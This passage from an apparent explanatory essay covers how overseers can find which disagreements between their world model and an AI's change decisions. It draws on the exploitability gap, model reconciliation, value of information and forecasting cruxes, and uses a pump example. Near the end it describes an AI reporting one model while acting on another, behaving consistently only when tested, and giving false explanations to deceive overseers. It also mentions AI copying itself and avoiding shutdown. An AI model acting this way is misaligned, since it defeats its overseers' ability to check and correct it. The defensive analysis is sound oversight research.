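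One suggestion for real robots, where large tests are impractical, is to rank three to five policies of clearly different strength. Such a test can expose a very poor model, but it gives little evidence about close decisions, and a random ranking of three policies has a one-in-six chance of being completely correct.

### The exploitability gap

Ranking a fixed set of policies also leaves out what happens once an optimiser starts searching the model for high rewards. Yu and colleagues propose measuring the *exploitability gap*:

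(value of the optimised policy in the model) − (value of the same policy in reality).

This gap differs from exploitability as defined earlier, which depends on reversals. Yu and colleagues found that essentially none of the roughly forty papers reported it, although researchers have long known that optimisers exploit errors in learned models.

If we again treat the overseers' model as reality, the gap is 2.28 in Case 1. It is zero in Case 2, because the AI's best policy there is "slow", which both models value at 9.0. It is also zero for the lamp, provided no policy depends on the colour. The gap therefore distinguishes the harmful disagreement from the harmless ones, which most of the earlier measures failed to do.

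However, the gap can't replace regret. If the AI's model leaves out the site fee of 0.3 per step, the gap is 3.0 even though every choice between pump speeds stays the same. If the AI is too pessimistic and puts p at 5% when it is really 1%, it runs the pump slowly, and the owner loses 0.17 even though the gap is zero. Yu and colleagues recommend also reporting regret whenever a strong policy is available for comparison.

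The gap is most useful for tracking one policy during optimisation. In Ariq and Ahmad's fine-tuning experiment, the gap grew from 43 to 223 for the policy whose real return collapsed, although that policy's predicted return barely changed.

Measuring the gap in the real world means running the optimised policy, which may be dangerous. Yu and colleagues suggest running only a safe subset of the plans, or using a trusted simulator. They also want researchers to check whether a model's uncertainty estimates predict its errors in value. This check is worth making before anyone relies on those estimates, because penalising uncertainty raised collisions in the lidar experiment.

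### Models of people

A robot's world model often has to predict people, and realism may be a poor guide to usefulness here too. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained simulated cars to drive among eight kinds of modelled drivers, and trained simulated robot hands to take an object from six kinds of modelled people. They then tested every policy against versions of all the human models fitted to separate data.

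Each measure of realism was judged by how much performance a robot would lose if its designers chose the training model that scored best on that measure. A loss of 0 means that the chosen model was the best available, and 1 means that it was the worst. Choosing by the Fréchet distance, a standard measure that compares the overall statistics of real and generated behaviour, led to the worst model for the handover task in all 14 versions of the test. Another measure, density, did well on the handover task but had losses as high as 0.85 on the road task. No measure worked consistently across both tasks.

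Some of the driver models that were most useful for training driving policies imitated people poorly. Jiang and colleagues tested policies among drivers that followed a standard rule-based model. Policies trained with five other driver models did better than the one trained with that same model. Three of the five were neural networks that crashed in 45% to 63% of their own simulations. They suspect that training in difficult traffic made the policies more robust, although training among drivers that moved at random did not work well.

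The final scores average over all the modelled drivers, including the random ones, so a realistic training model may look worse than it would in real traffic. The finding also applies only to which model makes the best training partner. Realism still matters for predicting what a particular person will do next.

### Evidence for safety-critical use

The tests so far have mostly used tasks where someone can say in advance what counts. In the gridworld, researchers knew exactly which six numbers mattered. A robot either picks up the object or doesn't, and a camera can usually show which. There is much less evidence that the same measures would work when nobody has a list of the relevant facts or a quick way to check success, as with an AI's effect on a river or on people who never appear in its data.

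Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. They are particularly concerned about developers who train and test a system in the same model. If the model understates the risk of skidding in rain, a car trained in it may learn to drive too fast and still pass the test. Similarly, a pump controller trained and tested in the AI's model would choose "fast" and score 9.17, the highest score possible in that model, whatever the true failure rate.

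Independent tests would help, but they can be hard to arrange. The brief points out that the most useful simulator for a self-driving shuttle often belongs to the company selling the shuttle, because the simulator relies on private details of the vehicle's sensors and known failures. A city buying the shuttle may then be unable to tell whether the shuttle is safe in general or only in the conditions the company chose to test. The brief recommends that people independent of the developer define the test conditions and carry out the evaluation. Until better methods exist, it also recommends keeping the rigorous field tests that existing safety rules require.

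## Sorting the disagreements that matter from the harmless ones

Independent tests and field trials are slow, and overseers can't run one for every difference between their own model and the AI's, so they need a way to find the few worth testing. The measures covered so far fit into a four-step procedure. Researchers have tried parts of it separately, but none of the studies described so far runs all four steps on one system, so the full procedure is a proposal.

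| Step | Evidence so far | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Discard differences that no reward or safety cost can register | Exact for small models; learned distances filter out distractions only partly | Using it to compare an AI with its overseers |
| Look for reversals among the available plans | Proofs, and trials on simulated robots | Searching large policy spaces with the overseers' model as the reference |
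| Trace each reversal to particular differences | Planning puzzles and small user studies | Tracing differences in probabilities |
| Decide what to check, whom to follow and what to forbid | Standard decision theory | Applying it to odds that overseers give an AI's model |

The overseers start by grouping states that behave alike, as bisimulation does. They count their safety penalties alongside the reward, so a leak into a river stays distinct from a leak into a tray. In Case 3, the green-lamp and red-lamp states fall into the same group, and the disagreement about the lamp needs no further attention unless some plan uses the lamp to set the speed.

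Next they check the available plans for reversals. This rules out Case 2, because "slow" is the best plan in both models, and leaves only Case 1.

### Tracing a reversal to its causes

Two real models may differ in hundreds of places, and a reversal doesn't show which differences caused it. Researchers who study how to explain robots' plans have a method for finding out, called *model reconciliation*. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot whose plan looks wrong to a person because the person's model differs from the robot's. The method searches for an explanation, which is the smallest set of changes to the person's model that would make the robot's plan optimal in it.

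One example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which can topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised. To carry a block somewhere, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. The operator doesn't know about the danger, so tucking the arm seems unnecessary to her. Adding one requirement to her model, that the arm must be tucked before the robot moves, is enough to justify the step.

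That explanation may stop working when the operator learns more. Moving also requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. If she later learns only that the torso must be down, she will think the plan is missing a separate "crouch" step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation, which keeps the plan optimal whatever other differences she learns about. For Fetch, it consists of two changes, neither of which justifies the plan by itself.

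| Changes to the operator's model | Best plan in the changed model |
|---|---|
| None | pick up, move, put down |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | pick up, crouch, move, put down |
| Tucking the arm lowers the torso | pick up, move, put down |
| Both | pick up, tuck, move, put down (tied with crouching) |

Someone who tested these differences one at a time would conclude that neither had anything to do with the tucking.

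The same thing can happen with the pump. Suppose that in the overseers' model a fast pump breaks down on 4% of steps and never restarts. In the AI's model it breaks down on 2% of steps, and half of the broken pumps restart immediately. "Fast" is worth 7.35 to the overseers. Switching either the breakdown rate or the restart rate alone to the AI's figure raises that to 8.47, so "slow" stays ahead at 9.0. Switching both cuts permanent failures to 1% of steps and raises "fast" to 9.17, so the choice changes only when both differences are switched together.

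So the search has to try combinations of differences, and each added difference doubles the number of combinations. Chakraborti and colleagues measured how this affects search time on standard planning puzzles. In one puzzle about stacking blocks, raising the number of differences from 3 to 10 increased the time to find the smallest explanation from 18 seconds to nearly two hours.

With ten differences between the models, the smallest explanations contained one to three changes, and the longer-lasting kind contained one to five. If leaving out a set of changes spoils the plan, the search for the longer-lasting kind can skip every larger set that contains it, which left between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 combinations to examine. Overseers can save more work by tracing only the reversals with a large regret.

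Model reconciliation moves the person's model towards the robot's, which makes sense when the robot has the newer map. But when the AI may be wrong, the result is better read as a list of what the overseers would have to believe for the AI's plan to be best, which they can then check. In Case 1, the only item on the list is that the failure rate is below 1.2%, so the overseers don't have to accept the AI's estimate of 1%.

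Running the search in the other direction shows that the AI's estimate would have to rise by only about 0.2 percentage points for "slow" to become its best plan, while the overseers' estimate would have to fall by 3.8 points for "fast" to become theirs. The AI's recommendation therefore depends on a very precise estimate.

Applying the method to the pump goes beyond what Chakraborti and colleagues tested. They assume that each action's outcome is certain, that the person's model is available, and that the person can find the best plan in it. Several explanations may also have the same minimal size. According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some of these more than others even though they are equivalent in theory.

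When the overseers have no written model, they can question the plan instead. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a person's question about why the plan doesn't do something else into an extra constraint on the planner. If an overseer asked, "Why not run slowly for the first ten steps?", the AI would plan again with that restriction, and she could compare the two plans. The comparison would only show what the AI's model predicts for the alternative, so she would still have to judge whether the prediction is plausible.

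### How people use these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation on people in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock search and rescue mission in which a robot inside a damaged building had an accurate map and a commander outside had an old one.

In one study, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants had to show that each route was correct and the best available, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimal. Participants were more convinced that map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the route's cost with that of the alternatives, much as the overseers would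 compare "fast" with "slow".

In another study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best one. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation lost 5. Most of those who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly. People asked less often when the route was the best on their own map, but they still asked about a third of the time.

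The robot could also have avoided explanations by doing what the commander expected. The best routes on the robot's map had an average cost of 5.5 and took an average of 2.5 map changes to explain. Routes that looked best on the old map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16. Requiring an AI to follow plans its overseers already find sensible can therefore lead to worse plans.

The studies are small, and the first recruited participants through an email to students. A more important limitation here is that the robot's map was always right, so the experiments show that people can follow a true explanation, but not whether they would notice a false one. Most of the commanders strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the game, which would be worrying if its map had been wrong.

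### Deciding whom to follow

Once the overseers know that the decision in Case 1 depends on the failure rate, they have to choose whether to run fast. Assuming for now that one of the two models is right, the regrets of 2.10 and 0.17 mean that running fast is worthwhile only if the AI is more than about 92% likely to be right. The overseers only have to decide whether they are that sure of the AI, without naming an exact probability. The best evidence is how often the AI has been right in earlier disputes of the same kind.

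People who disagree could also try to find out who is right. The *value of information* is how much a piece of information raises the payoff they can expect. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) attributes the idea to Howard (1966) and Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961).

If the AI is equally likely to be right or wrong, the overseers run the pump slowly, for a payoff of 9.0. If they could first learn whether the AI is right, they would run the pump fast when it is, for a payoff of 9.17, and slowly when it isn't. That averages 9.087, so learning the truth is worth 0.087. An inspection that settles the question is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the payoff by 0.05, but not if it reduces it by 0.10.

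| Probability that the AI is right | Better choice without a check | Value of learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | slow | 0.03 |
| 50% | slow | 0.087 |
| 92% | about equal | 0.16 |
| 99% | fast | 0.02 |

A check is worth most when the overseers are close to changing their minds. In Case 2 and Case 3 it is worth nothing at any odds, because they would make the same choice whatever they learned. These figures are for a single pump. If a plant has a hundred pumps with the same unknown failure rate, one inspection informs the decision about all of them and is worth 8.7 at even odds.

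Most real checks are less conclusive, and a weak one can be worthless. Suppose the engineers run a spare pump fast for twenty steps. If it survives, the probability that the AI is right rises from 50% to 70%, well short of the 92% needed to change the decision. If it breaks, the case for "slow" gets stronger. The overseers will choose "slow" either way, so the trial has no value for this decision, although it teaches them something about the pump.

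A hundred steps without a failure would raise the probability to 98% and change the choice. But even a pump as reliable as the AI expects has a 63% chance of failing within a hundred steps, so this longer trial is worth only 0.026.

Picking checks by how much uncertainty they remove is therefore a mistake. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that this rule can select a check worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one. Suppose the overseers are unsure of two facts. The first is equally likely to be true or false, and a wrong guess leads to a loss of 0.02. The second has a 10% chance of being true, and overlooking it if it is true leads to a loss of 2.0. Checking the first removes about twice as much uncertainty, but it prevents an average loss of 0.01, compared with 0.20 for checking the second.

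The value of a check also depends on what people already know. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a signal's value as the improvement it adds to the information already available, including the decisions of other people or AI systems. A vibration sensor may be very useful to overseers who have nothing else, but much less useful if they already have an AI forecast that accounts for the vibration.

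Forbidding a plan makes sense when the odds are below the threshold and no check is worth running. At the pump, a ban on running fast until someone shows that the failure rate is below 1.2% loses at most 0.17. A ban also makes sense where the overseers have set a limit on harm, such as the regulator's 10% cap on the chance of failure. If a plan breaks the limit in either model, higher expected earnings can't make up for it, so the plan should wait until a check shows which model is right about the harm.

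### Looking for the questions that matter

People have tried something similar with their own disagreements. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts in the field, and the 11 "skeptics" were mostly superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

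For eight weeks the participants read, argued and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and several people who changed their forecasts gave reasons unrelated to the discussions. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

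The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Six other questions, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year, were worth nothing to the median member of either group.

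This is partly because a person's forecast today has to equal the average of the forecasts she expects to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, so no single question can be expected to move her far. The two sides also cared about different things. The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about progress in aligning AI, while those for the skeptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

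The study may have missed some cruxes because Rosenberg and colleagues asked for forecasts conditional on each question separately. Two events that would be alarming only in combination would not have shown up. A one-at-a-time search fails on the Fetch robot for the same reason.

They also measured changes in belief rather than the changes in choice that overseers need to know about. One skeptic argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of a disaster killing most of humanity is 1% or 25%. If that is right, much of the gap is like Case 2, where a large disagreement leaves the decision unchanged. Asking both groups which policies they supported, and which answers would change that support, would have tested this.

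Some evidence suggests that deliberately searching for cruxes is worthwhile. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute held structured interviews with 24 experts and forecasters and got questions with a higher value of information than comparable ones from forecasting platforms. Full agreement is unlikely, however. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint test. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% called it complicated.

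### Why the overseers need priorities

Better arguments and smarter participants would not remove the cost of reaching agreement. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers N participants, human or AI, who exchange messages until their expectations on M separate tasks are within ε of each other, with high probability. He proves that for some tasks and starting beliefs, every possible way of communicating takes at least on the order of

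M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

Multiplying the number of tasks by a hundred also multiplies the minimum amount of communication by a hundred, and going from two participants to four quadruples it. Tightening the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles it. The proof assumes that the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so a more capable AI would not lower the minimum. If the participants start from different beliefs, one broad class of methods requires additional communication that grows with the number of possible states.

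This is a strong argument for agreeing on fewer things, but it assumes the worst case. Two models that differ in a few known places may be far easier to reconcile. A commenter on Nayebi's summary, *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, raised the related objection that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. An AI already absorbs an enormous number of bits from its training text.

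That objection seems right for common knowledge but not for rare hazards, which training data hardly cover. Nayebi shows that when participants learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, the number of samples needed to find a disagreement about a very unlikely event grows in inverse proportion to the event's probability. For the fire with a 1 in 20,000 chance per fast step, that is on the order of 10,000 samples. He concludes that oversight should concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety rather than try to cover everything evenly.

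Nayebi also points out that the participants may need to agree only on the best action, not on every expected value. The sorting procedure relies on the same idea. In Case 1, the two sides can disagree about whether the failure rate is 2% or 5%, as long as they agree that it is above 1.2%.

### How the procedure can fail

An option that nobody listed can make the comparison pointless. Suppose the pump also has a medium speed, which earns 0.95 per step and fails 0.2% of the time in both models. It is worth 9.33 in both, more than "fast" or "slow" in either, so there was no need to settle the dispute over 1% and 5%. An omission can also be dangerous, for example if the AI discovers that it can bypass a safety valve. The warning sign is an action or a proposal that isn't on the list. The best response is to forbid unlisted actions until someone has run the procedure on them, and to look for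 them in advance by asking the planner for its best plan under various restrictions. This delays some improvements, but the delay usually matters little.

The AI may also act on a different model from the one it reports. One sign is that it makes a losing choice according to its own figures, such as running the pump fast while reporting a failure rate of 5%. The bets on the number of failures can expose the same mismatch. But an AI would pass both checks if it kept its reports and choices consistent whenever someone was testing it.

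Explanations have this weakness too. Chakraborti and colleagues require each one to be true in the planner's own model, and they warn that without this requirement, a planner could deceive people with explanations it knows to be false. Overseers who can't read the AI's model can't enforce this, so they do better to test the explanation against the world. If it depends on a failure rate below 1.2%, for example, they can measure that rate, and the AI's sincerity then matters much less.

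Errors that both models share are harder to notice, because comparing the models doesn't reveal them. For example, participants in the forecasting study disagreed about extinction but shared some expectations about progress. The median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would be solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 20%. By 2026, AI systems were solving problems that had been open for decades.

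Errors that both models share show up only when an outcome surprises both sides. For example, both models of the pump say that a slow pump never fails, so one breakdown at slow speed would refute them both. The overseers should keep a record of such surprises and compare both models with a third built from different data. They should also have safeguards that depend on neither model, such as a tray under every pump.

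Finally, a harmless difference can become decisive when circumstances change. In Case 2, the models are the same as in Case 1, but the only alternative to "fast" is selling the pump for 5.0. Learning which model is right is then worth 0.71 at even odds, about eight times as much as in Case 1.

New decisions can have the same effect. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) proves that every kind of information is worth at least as much in problem A as in problem B exactly when A amounts to B with a separate decision added. So someone who has to order spare parts as well as choose a speed has at least as much reason to learn the failure rate as someone who only chooses a speed, and probably more. Adding an option to the same decision can instead make information less valuable. In Case 1, adding the medium speed makes the failure rate of "fast" irrelevant.

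The best protection is to keep the discarded differences on file, each with a note of what would make it matter again. For Case 2 the note would be "any alternative to 'fast' worth between 3.57 and 6.90", and for the lamp it would be "any rule that depends on the colour". When the options, rewards or safety costs change, the overseers can use the notes to decide which comparisons to repeat.
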